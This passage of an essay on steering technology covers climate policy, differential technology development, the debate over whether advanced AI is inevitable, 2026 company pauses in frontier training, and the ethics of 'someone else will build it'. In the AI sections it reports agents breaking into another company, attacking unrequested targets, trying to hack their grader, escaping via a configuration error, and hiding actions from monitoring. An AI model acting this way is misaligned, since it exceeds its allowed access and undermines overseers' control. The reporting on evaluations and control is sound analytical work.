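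In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, policy can change the destination as well, because without it all research stays in the dirty sector forever. But in another version of the model, dirty production uses up a limited resource. As the resource becomes scarce, its price rises, and research may move to clean technology without government help. So this model, too, can be consistent with a fixed destination, although the move could take generations because coal won't run short for a very long time.

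Solar power therefore fits Clancy's middle position, in which policy affects when a technology arrives more than which technology arrives. Nobody can check what would have happened without the subsidies. Perhaps cheap nuclear power would have filled the gap, and solar panels would have remained a niche product. For the climate, though, timing mattered most. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so emissions from coal burned before solar panels become cheap keep warming the planet afterward.

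The spread of solar power also bears on whether competition between countries defeats steering. A country that gives up a useful technology may lose ground to its rivals, but a country that makes a substitute cheap gives them a reason to follow. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, mainly because grid electricity had become expensive. By contrast, in a model that Hémous (2024) summarises in *Green Innovation and Climate Policies*, a carbon tax in one group of countries drives polluting factories abroad, where they attract more research into dirty methods, and worldwide emissions may even rise. Hémous proposes combining subsidies for clean technology with a tax on trade.

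### Putting the safer technology first

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the same idea to technologies that could cause a global catastrophe. He introduced differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. For example, he wanted defences against molecular nanotechnology weapons to be in place before many states could build them. He thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, so his proposal concerns the order in which technologies arrive.

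The order in which technologies arrive can matter a great deal, even if all of them are certain to arrive. Suppose that a new weapon brings a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year until someone develops a defence, and no chance after that. If the defence comes ten years after the weapon, the total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10 percent. If the defence comes first, the risk is zero.

Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues, including Allan Dafoe, developed the idea in a 2022 paper on differential technology development. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk, which coal power can illustrate:

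- **Safety technologies** make the risky technology itself less harmful, as equipment that captures carbon dioxide at the power station does.
- **Defensive technologies** limit the damage without changing the source, as sea walls do.
- **Substitute technologies** provide similar benefits at lower risk, as solar panels do.

Steering invention toward lower risk requires being able to tell which technologies reduce risk and to change their relative timing. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that both are sometimes possible. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago responds to the claim by Barnett and colleagues that technology follows a fixed order. He considers renewable energy one of history's most profound examples of steering, and points out that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. His other examples are less convincing. The Moon landings show that a government can bring a technology forward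 by decades, but they have little to do with reducing risk. He also wants developers to favour AI that assists workers over AI that replaces them.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, in a 2023 essay. He wanted inventors to concentrate on tools that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and systems that help people check what they read. He also wanted these tools to work without a central authority that could misuse them. He compared this to Switzerland, whose mountains long helped its people defend themselves and keep power local. Buterin disagreed both with people in the technology industry who wanted everything to advance as fast as possible and with others who wanted governments or a few trusted companies to control AI.

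Defensive technology may not be ready in time, a risk Buterin came to take seriously. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he considered a temporary worldwide cut in computing power as a last resort if AI became dangerous quickly. That would need the kind of central coordination he had hoped to avoid.

In their work on steering technological progress, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz focus on wages. They ask when a society should favour AI that complements labour, meaning that it makes workers more valuable to employers. Suppose a machine that replaces workers would raise owners' income by 17 and lower workers' income by 5, a total gain of 12. A tool that assists workers would raise owners' income by 6 and workers' income by 4, a total gain of 10. If the government can move money at no cost, the machine is better, because the government can take 9 from the owners and give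 it to the workers. The workers then gain 4, as they would with the tool, and the owners gain 8 instead of 6.

But if half of any transfer is lost in collecting and distributing it, the government has to take 18 from the owners to give the workers that 9, and the owners end up worse off than before the machine. The tool is then the better choice. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that steering is worth more where redistribution works badly. They also find that as technology reduces the value of labour, the benefits of steering rise at first, but beyond some point they fall and redistribution becomes the better policy. Their argument therefore supports steering during a transition much more than it supports protecting jobs forever.

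### Acting early and knowing late

All these proposals face Collingridge's dilemma, that people learn a technology's effects only once it has become hard to change. This happened with CFCs, which were introduced as a safer substitute for the poisonous gases in early refrigerators, such as sulphur dioxide. Leaks of those gases had killed people in their homes. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues found that CFCs were neither poisonous nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, but by then manufacturers were using them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

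Anyone choosing safer technologies in 1930 would have backed CFCs, but their history also suggests that late action can succeed. The first limits on CFCs were modest, but they led companies to invent substitutes, and the lower cost of giving up CFCs helped governments agree on stricter limits. Sandbrink and colleagues likewise argue that it can be worth changing the balance between technologies even after a harmful one has spread. Replacing CFCs was easier than replacing coal will be, because a few large companies made most CFCs and the chemicals were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

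Governments also sometimes fail to steer a technology even after experts have warned of its dangers. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but drivers could still buy it in Algeria until 2021. In such cases, a government willing to act on the warnings would have helped more than better forecasts.

Collingridge, who wanted technology to stay easy to correct, warned in later work against projects built in very large units over many years. A solar farm can stop expanding after any panel, but a half-built reactor is useless until finished. His advice is sensible for physical equipment but less useful for knowledge such as the recipe for a dangerous virus, which nobody can take back once it is public.

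### Shields that help attackers

Many protective technologies also have harmful uses. A program that finds software flaws so they can be repaired will find the same flaws for a thief. Researchers who study how a virus might become more infectious, in order to prepare a vaccine, may show someone else how to make it so. Some defences are dangerous even when they work as intended. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against missiles, partly because a country that felt safe from attack might be more willing to strike first.

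The best reply is to choose defences that are of almost no use to an attacker. An air filter removes both natural and engineered viruses, and nobody can turn it into a weapon. It also protects everyone in the room, so one country's filters don't threaten another. This test rules out much of the research that its supporters call defensive. It also leaves fewer options for AI, because understanding a system better may help developers make it more capable as well as safer.

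Even the direction of an effect can be hard to predict. The American shale gas boom made natural gas cheap, and gas produces less carbon dioxide than coal. Hémous and three colleagues built a model of the American electricity industry in which cheap gas also draws researchers away from green technology. In the model, emissions fall at first as gas replaces coal, but they may end up higher later because green technology is delayed. American patents for green energy did decline relative to other patents during the boom, though cheap imported solar panels may also have discouraged inventors.

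Climate policy has an advantage over other kinds of steering because a finance ministry can tax each tonne of carbon dioxide without knowing which invention will replace coal, and leave inventors to find out. The risk of an engineered virus or an AI system has no comparable unit, so funders have to choose particular projects, and some of their choices will be wrong. They can lose less when they are wrong by starting with things that would be worth having anyway. Cleaner air in schools and offices, for example, would prevent a lot of ordinary flu even if nobody ever released an engineered virus.

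## Is the course of AI still open to choice?

The subsidies that made solar panels cheap had decades to work. The leading AI developers are often only months apart, and Barnett and colleagues argue that nobody can keep them, or others like them, from building machines that do nearly all human work. Their essay *The future of AI is already written* (October 2025) has four main premises:

1. People discover the tech tree and do not design it. Technologies appear soon after they become possible, in roughly the same order and the same way whatever anyone chooses.
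2. Efforts to prevent a technology fail if it offers its adopters a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage, though people may manage to delay or regulate it.
3. AI offers such an advantage, because a machine could in principle do any task. A country that goes without AI will quickly fall far behind.
4. AI that replaces workers will eventually outcompete AI that assists them.

They conclude that AI able to do virtually every job is inevitable, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it. Even if they are right, those who hasten it may still be to blame.

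Mechanize, the company the three founded, aims to automate work, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Luke Drago answers it point by point in *Technocalvinism*, and his company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI models that each serve one person. Both sides therefore have a commercial interest in what they predict customers will want.

### Is the order of inventions fixed?

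Multiple discovery is decent evidence that important inventions would arrive anyway, but much weaker evidence that nobody can change their order or form.

Drago points to societies that had what they needed for an invention but solved the problem another way. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long, but ran no carts on them. The Incas carried goods on the backs of llamas. Some historians attribute the absence of carts to a lack of strong draught animals, but Drago replies that people could have pushed carts themselves.

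Someone who believes technology develops in a fixed order could say that carts did eventually reach Mexico. Drago rightly calls this unfalsifiable, since a prediction with no deadline can never fail. But the Maya's neighbours had no carts either, so doing without them put nobody at a disadvantage. AI developers, by contrast, have well-funded rivals who study one another's products.

Drago argues that several decisions brought general AI decades closer. Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, when it might have earned more by keeping it secret. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and donors who expected no return promised it a billion dollars. It later released ChatGPT, which most people at the company did not expect to succeed, and the release set off the AI investment boom. Drago also notes that experts' estimates of the time until general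 AI arrives have shrunk tenfold since 2020.

A delay of several years seems more likely than one of decades. The shrinking estimates show that progress surprised the experts, but they are little evidence of how long other companies would have taken. Researchers elsewhere were already working with attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, and chips were improving for everyone. Even a delay of several years would have mattered, and a different company might now be in the lead.

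### An advantage too large to refuse

The claim that people won't give up a technology that offers large advantages has little history to support it, since few past technologies promised as much as AI does, and the case of nuclear weapons is mixed. Drago thinks the claim can't be disproved, because its defenders can say of any abandoned technology that its advantage was never decisive. For AI, however, Barnett and colleagues have said in advance what would prove the claim wrong. The United States and China would have to agree to go without AI that can replace most workers, and keep to that agreement for fifty years while knowing how to build it, but nobody has tried this.

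The claim that AI offers such an advantage looks stronger than it did in 2025, at least for the companies that build it. In 2026 METR, an organisation that times AI models on software tasks, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of help from AI. A developer that refused this help would soon fall behind.

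The advantage to a country is less clear. Barnett and colleagues say that a nation which doesn't adopt AI will fall behind, but adopting AI is different from building it first. Most countries fly jet aircraft they could not make. A government could therefore join an agreement to slow the most advanced research and still let its factories and hospitals use existing systems.

A system that its owner can't control may also give no advantage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, an AI start-up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. Such a weapon would be of little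 use to a general, just as a germ that infects both armies would be. Nixon gave up biological weapons partly for that reason.

Barnett and colleagues could answer that governments and companies act on the advantage they expect, and that the gains from AI have so far been much larger than the damage. OpenAI then tightened its security and carried on, which fits this answer. But this answer makes the advantage partly a matter of judgement, and a bad enough accident could change that judgement.

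Drago accepts that the incentives are strong and looks for people who could resist them. Very few researchers can advance the best models, so their choice of employer matters. He says Meta offered one of them a billion dollars, was refused, and reportedly had to add half a billion. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives some evidence that such people have influence. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, though his position gives him an obvious reason to believe this. The influence of individual researchers may also be shrinking, because AI now does part of their work.

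### Can workers with tools compete?

Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning rooms. A person with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be in the room, so the number of people limits how many rooms can be cleaned at once. A manufacturer could build a thousand humanoid robots to clean a thousand rooms at the same time with nobody present. They think the same reasoning applies to almost every job.

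Drago replies that tools for workers could stay ahead for a long time. They have more potential customers than systems that replace whole departments, so their makers would get feedback sooner and could move down a learning curve, as makers of solar panels did. People who fear for their jobs would pay for anything that kept them useful. A model trained on one person's knowledge and designed to serve that person's interests might do some tasks better than a general system. Drago also hopes for very capable narrow systems, like the protein-structure program AlphaFold, that leave other work to people.

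He admits that having many customers does not necessarily mean making a lot of money. If many people lost their incomes before the tools were good enough, the market for the tools would shrink too. He also supports his case with judgements from 2025 that AI agents were clumsy, but the agents have improved greatly since then.

Whether AI replaces a worker or assists one can depend on how often it makes errors and how much they cost to fix. Suppose an accountant costs $40 an hour and needs ten hours to prepare a set of accounts. With an AI tool that costs $5 per set, the accountant only spends an hour checking the result, for a total of $45. The AI alone costs $5, but one set in twenty contains an error that costs $1,000 to fix. This adds an average of $50 per set, for a total of $55, so the accountant keeps the job. Once fewer than one set in 25 contains an error, the AI alone is cheaper.

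Suppose a new liability law makes each error cost $5,000. The accountant is then worth paying until errors fall below one in 125. So Barnett and colleagues are probably right about the long run for work where customers care only about the result and errors keep getting rarer. But the law can change how long a person remains worth paying, and it can require a human to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a defendant. Some customers will also pay for a person because they prefer one. A country with strict rules might lose business to one with lax rules, so Dafoe's argument about competition applies here too.

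### What would follow if they are right

If all four premises are true, somebody will eventually build AI that can do most work, as long as industrial society survives and competitors can't hold one another to an agreement to stop. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that today's companies will build it with current methods and at the current pace.

How AI is built matters because two systems can be equally good at accounting while one follows instructions and the other deceives its users. Companies will lose customers who notice deception, but competition may do little about faults that appear only in rare situations. Who builds AI matters because developers differ in what they let outsiders inspect and whom they answer to. The speed of development matters because people need time to find faults and write laws. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay and regulation may be possible,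 which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the only real choice is between hastening and waiting.

They could call these differences details, since they claim only that technologies will arrive in "roughly" the same way. But whether an AI system helps a stranger make a weapon matters a great deal to anyone the weapon might hurt. If "roughly" allows for differences that large, people who accept everything in the essay can still argue about nearly all of AI policy.

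### What companies delayed in 2026

Some of these choices came up in practice in 2026. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic proposed giving up advanced AI altogether, so the evidence is about the other things people can steer, starting with timing.

In August OpenAI reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models on September 20 and resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security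 concerns*.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from closed research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by popular web software, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). So even a short delay can be useful if a company knows how to use it.

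On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time for security and alignment. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

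Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep developing better methods during the delay and can use them when training starts.

If that is right, Anthropic probably also lost little of its lead through the delay, so it is weak evidence that a company will give up a large advantage. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not explain the rise. The post adds that nobody outside the company can check either the original date or the new one. Anthropic had mentioned a delay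 of more than a month in an October filing to investors. The blogger believes there really was some kind of delay, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

The same post mentions a larger sacrifice. Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months. This is the company's own account, but holding back a finished product for four months is much better evidence of restraint than a six-week delay before training.

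### Which work comes first

Anthropic will also now wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work during that time. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

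These waits should have more effect than a single delay, because they apply again with every new model. Lifland gives the following median estimates, and stresses that the uncertainty is high:

| Wait before a new model may help improve its successors | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
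| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates assume that developers keep to the rule the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A company could weaken either version of the rule by labelling ordinary research as safety work, and Anthropic currently decides for itself which of its research counts as safety work.

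Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Safety researchers had little to study then, but today's models show many of the faults they want to understand. This is Collingridge's dilemma again. Waiting has produced better information, but the technology now has much more money and national rivalry behind it.

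### Changing what AI does

OpenAI halted the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* reports that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI therefore withheld a highly capable model because of how it behaved, which is a choice about form. It is harder to say how much better the later version behaves, because OpenAI both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it.

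Governments have acted against particular uses of AI. On December 2 a European Union ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, began to apply. Nobody expects such apps to make a country richer or safer, so the ban is easy to reconcile with Barnett and colleagues' argument. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties affect products that European companies want to sell. Lawmakers acted faster against a harmful use with little economic value than on rules that would cost businesses more, roughly as the argument from competition predicts.

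American law has changed less. In late September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. None of the three major proposals from members of Congress had passed by December 4. Amodei, quoted by Lifland, says the government should be able to block a company's internal training and use of a model, as well as its release, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. This power would slow the technology more than control over releases alone, because companies can use a model for their own research without releasing it.

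### What a coordinated slowdown would need

OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards. It asks developers to agree on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with limits that could change as safeguards improve (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The agreement is meant to avoid the situation of the two states that each buy a weapon neither wants, since companies can slow down without losing ground to each other if they do it together.

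An agreement of this kind needs a common measure of progress. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

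Amodei's plan is more specific about checking. He wants independent evaluators inside each company, with about the same access as employees. A trial at OpenAI suggests that this would help. The evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

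Companies also need legal permission to slow down together. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, since competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A law that applied to every domestic developer would avoid this problem and could include penalties, but it would not cover foreign developers.

American companies' lead determines how long they could slow down alone. Amodei puts it at 6 to 12 months in most cases, but he says an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, then, some of the time would have to come from China slowing down too, or from measures such as the export controls on chips that he supports. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which makes an international agreement close to essential. He would pause AI research as soon as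 possible to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiate. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

Verification would have to be very good. In the earlier example of two states, inspectors had to catch more than 60 percent of cheats in time when the land at stake was worth 5. If it were worth 100, they would need to catch more than 98 percent. Catching cheats in time also gets harder as AI speeds up research, because a cheat could gain more in each month before inspectors noticed. On the other hand, the largest training runs are much easier to find than a germ laboratory, because they need data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors would still have to know what the chips were doing, and satellite photographs would not reveal better algorithms.

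Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and these are separate objections. If a pause is infeasible because China would continue, a verified agreement that included China would remove that objection. If a pause is undesirable because AI could cure diseases, it would be undesirable even if everyone joined. This second objection is a judgement about benefits and risks, and doesn't bear on whether AI's course is inevitable. Mowshowitz asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Amodei's answer would show how much of the disagreement is about whether a pause is possible and how much is about whether it is desirable.

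### Could deliberate choice outweigh blind forces?

For most of history, people did not choose the large forces that shaped their lives. They made cheese long before anyone knew about bacteria, and they spread farming, markets and states without planning the world that resulted. A "choice transition" would be a lasting change after which deliberate steering has more influence than blind forces over which new forces arise and how strong they become.

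A democracy whose citizens understood the likely effects of a technology could steer it by letting some new markets develop freely and stopping others before they became powerful. This would not require a single ruler or control over everything. The transition would probably be gradual, like the Industrial Revolution.

Steering the course of AI would require people who care about the long-term future, can foresee the effects of their actions well enough, and can coordinate to act on that foresight. All three already exist to some degree. For instance, governments agreed to limit CFCs after chemists explained the danger. In AI, foresight seems to be ahead of coordination. Developers have described in some detail the accidents they fear, but the measures they took in 2026 were mostly ones each company chose for itself and could end at any time.

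AI could make a choice transition easier by improving forecasts, helping negotiators find terms that all sides prefer, and helping inspectors check compliance. It could also make one harder. A company today can follow its owners' values even when this reduces profit, partly because rivals can't instantly expand and take its customers. A rival run by AI might expand very quickly and act without scruples, which would make it harder for other companies to act on theirs. And if AI greatly speeds up research, people may have to make the most important decisions before their institutions have adapted.

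The idea is hard to test because early steps toward a choice transition look much like ordinary politics until people know whether they worked. A transition also wouldn't necessarily be good. Well-informed voters in many countries could bring it about together, but so could one government or company with a decisive lead in AI. In that case, everyone else might find that government's or company's choices almost impossible to undo.

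## Would inevitability excuse those who hasten the outcome?

Some people believe a technology will arrive whatever anyone does, and conclude that they may build it or even that they ought to hurry it along. They usually justify building it by saying that a rival would do the same work anyway, and hurrying it by pointing to the long rise of complexity. Even if they are right that the technology will arrive, that isn't enough to support either conclusion.

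### Reasons to help complexity rise

The evolutionary theorist John Stewart (2019), in *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity*, accepts that nobody has found a general push toward complexity. He argues for a narrower trend, in which living things join into ever larger cooperative groups, from molecules in the first cells to nation states. Cooperation benefits the members of a group, but free riders undermine it. It therefore grows where what he calls management rewards members who contribute and restrains those who don't, as a state does when it pays soldiers and punishes thieves. The next step would be one organisation for the whole planet. Natural selection can't produce that, because Earth has room for only one, and it would have no rivals here. Stewart concludes that people have to build it deliberately.

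Stewart starts from a wish that he thinks nearly everyone shares, that humanity should survive and contribute to something larger than itself, so he isn't trying to derive a duty from facts alone. He then argues that survival requires following the trend. The reasoning is valid, but the duty comes entirely from the wish. The trend is only evidence about what helps us survive, and that evidence is weakest for the step he recommends, world government. Competition eliminated badly organised cells and badly run states, but a badly run world government would have no competitor to replace it. There may be a good case for global control of nuclear weapons, but it depends on what those weapons do, not on whether states have been growing.

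Ken Solis, the physician who criticised Chaisson's measure of complexity, holds that complex systems have value in themselves. In a 2022 article in the Journal of Big History, he defines the good as whatever "perpetuates or enhances net positive, deep informational artifacts and relevant processes". His main examples are complex systems such as animals, societies and forests. He associates entropy with the bad and order with the good because a body or a society can fail in far more ways than it can work, just as a bedroom can be messy in far more ways than it can be tidy. He adds that without complex systems there would be no moral agents, and so no ethics.

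Without complex systems there would be no torturers either, so being necessary for ethics doesn't make something good. Solis deals with harmful systems by adding the words "net positive", which let him give up smallpox without regret. But then harm, not complexity, decides the hard cases. His theory also gives little support to people who want more advanced machines. He doesn't count a microprocessor as a complex system, so it has value only because people find it useful. In a later book, *Complex-Information Theory* (2025), he reports that a philosopher told him the project had a fatal flaw when he described it to her.

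Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), from the blog of the physicist Guillaume Verdon (who writes as Beff Jezos), starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter can adapt to absorb and dissipate more energy. The notes infer that the universe favours civilisations that capture ever more usable energy, and treat life, intelligence and capitalism as products of the same process. They call on supporters to follow "the will of the universe" and help this process accelerate, even if machines eventually replace living bodies. England was more cautious about his idea, writing in a 2015 paper, quoted in a comment on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, that it should seem "too simple an idea to be true".

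Solis and the e/acc writers both start from thermodynamics and admire complex civilisations. But Solis treats entropy as the enemy, while the e/acc writers think the universe favours producing it faster. Physics can't settle who is right because they disagree about what to value. A reader commenting on the e/acc notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back in the soil.

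### Hume's gap and Huxley's thief

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), complained that writers on morality move from how things are to how they ought to be without explaining the step. Someone who argues that we should help complexity rise because it has risen leaves out the premise that more complexity is good. Hume also argued that a relation between things isn't enough to make an act wrong. A sapling that outgrows and kills its parent tree stands in the same relation to it as a child who murders a parent, but nobody blames the sapling. Many philosophers reject Hume's view that moral judgements come from feeling, but his demand for the missing premise doesn't depend on it.

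The biologist T. H. Huxley, in *Evolution and Ethics* (1894), made a similar criticism of people who drew moral lessons from evolution. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but argued that immoral ones had too, so the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. He also argued that "fittest" does not mean "best", because if the northern hemisphere froze, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley concluded that society makes ethical progress by combating the struggle for existence, which he called the "cosmic process", and not by imitating it.

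The Spectator objected in 1893 that evolution had produced moral obligation as surely as it had shaped the falcon's beak. John Dewey, in an 1898 essay also called *Evolution and Ethics*, pointed out that Huxley hadn't opposed morality to nature as strictly as his most famous lines suggest. These replies count against Huxley's picture of morality as nature's enemy, but not against his point about the thief. If both kindness and cruelty evolved, we can't tell from their origin which to prefer. For the same reason, nobody has a duty to resist complexity just because it is rising.

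### Would a law of nature need help?

If a law guaranteed rising complexity, as some of the proposed laws come close to doing, it would no more need supporters than gravity does. Drago makes this point about people who call AI inevitable. But people have often worked for outcomes they believed were already determined. Marx thought revolution was a law of history and wrote a pamphlet calling for it, and Calvin preached constantly though he believed God had already chosen whom to save.

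Drago's argument is a little too quick. An outcome can be certain because people will work for it, and Marx said that a society could at least shorten the birth pangs. But this answer bases the duty to hasten the outcome on the claim that sooner is better than later, not on the law, and that claim needs its own defence. A critic quoted in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a forum discussion, says that e/acc supporters answer Hume's objection by replying that anyone who fights the universe will lose. If that is a fair report, they have replaced a claim about what is good with one about what is unavoidable, which gives nobody a reason to hurry.

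### What one company's exit changes

The argument that someone else will build it anyway is harder to dismiss, because it can be right about the consequences. Suppose company A is one of several working on a technology that will kill 100 people a month until a defence is ready. The technology arrives 60 months before the defence if A stays, but if A leaves, a rival finishes it just one month later than A would have.

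| What A does | Months without a defence | Deaths per month | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 60 | 100 | 6,000 |
| Leaves, and an equally careful rival takes over | 59 | 100 | 5,900 |
| Leaves, and a less careful rival takes over | 59 | 110 | 6,490 |
| Leaves to the same rival, with a 10 percent chance that others follow and add a year's delay | 57.8 on average | 110 | 6,358 |

A month's delay can therefore save a hundred lives, even though the technology still arrives. But it saves them only if the defence still comes on the same date. If researchers can't start on the defence until the technology exists, the defence comes a month later too, and the delay only postpones the deaths.

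Who builds the technology can easily matter more than a month's delay. If the rival's version killed just two more people a month, A's departure would cause more deaths overall. This is the best argument for staying, but every company can make it about its competitors, and they can't all be the most careful. A's departure could also lead others to follow. Even with the less careful rival, leaving would save lives if the chance of that were above about 37 percent. Nobody knows that chance in advance, and a company that wants to stay has a motive to underestimate it.

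None of this excuses a company that speeds up the race. If A works so hard that the technology arrives six months earlier, 6,600 people die, which is more than would have died if A had left the work to the careless rival. Barnett and colleagues want to hire engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". An engineer who accelerates something makes a difference, so the claim that it would have happened anyway can't be the whole defence.

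Their other defence is that full automation would bring medical cures and great wealth, so delaying it would cause deaths. If true, that is a legitimate reason to hurry, but it has to be weighed against the harm. Drago quotes Barnett's own estimate of a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence level within 20 years, although Barnett expects most people to have other income by then. The argument then depends on whether cures would come soon enough to justify such risks, and inevitability is no longer relevant to it.

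### Glover on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975). He separated the claim that someone else will do it from others, such as the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Against the latter, he imagined a hundred bandits who rob a hundred villagers of their lunch. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so no villager could notice what any one bandit took, but the villagers go hungry. Glover thought each bandit was responsible for a share of the harm.

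Replacement is a different problem because the whole harm happens whether or not a particular person takes part. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), course notes on Glover's essay, describes his example of a job in a chemical weapons laboratory that someone else will take if the candidate refuses. Glover's main reply was to look for effects that people overlook. A refusal can make the next refusal easier, and each acceptance can make the work seem more normal. He called these effects spirals.

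Even if there are no such effects, objections based on fairness and integrity remain. Glover thought that someone who stops helping to push a car wrongs the others because they have to push harder, while someone who doesn't vote burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* replies that unfairness may be wrong even when it burdens nobody. A company that carries on while its competitors hold back would take advantage of their restraint, whatever the effect on the final date. Glover named the integrity objection after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies might come into the world, but not through him. Glover was wary of this principle because it can lead people to keep their own hands clean even when this harms others.

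Kagan (2011) points out in *Do I Make a Difference?* that consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, seem unable to condemn an act that changes nothing. He answers that an act which probably makes no difference may have a small chance of making a large one. Suppose a laboratory has to postpone a project by 20 days each time it loses another 20 engineers. A given resignation has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a 20-day delay, so it delays the project by one day on average.

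Mark Budolfson criticises Glover and defends the common view that nobody has to do something they know to be both burdensome and futile. His main example is cutting one's own greenhouse gas emissions. The principle seems reasonable, but it covers few of the people who build AI. An engineer with several other good offers gives up little by refusing one job, and in a field where companies pay enormous sums for a few researchers, refusing is unlikely to be futile. An essay on the website Butterflies and Wheels observes that people mostly say "somebody else will" when they would lose something by holding back. They may still be right, but this is a reason to have someone else check their estimates.

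Even when someone else would certainly have acted in a person's place, that affects what the person should do more than whether they are responsible for what they did. If ten thieves are watching an unlocked bicycle, the one who takes it still has to return it, even though another would have taken it.

### When people believe that steering is impossible

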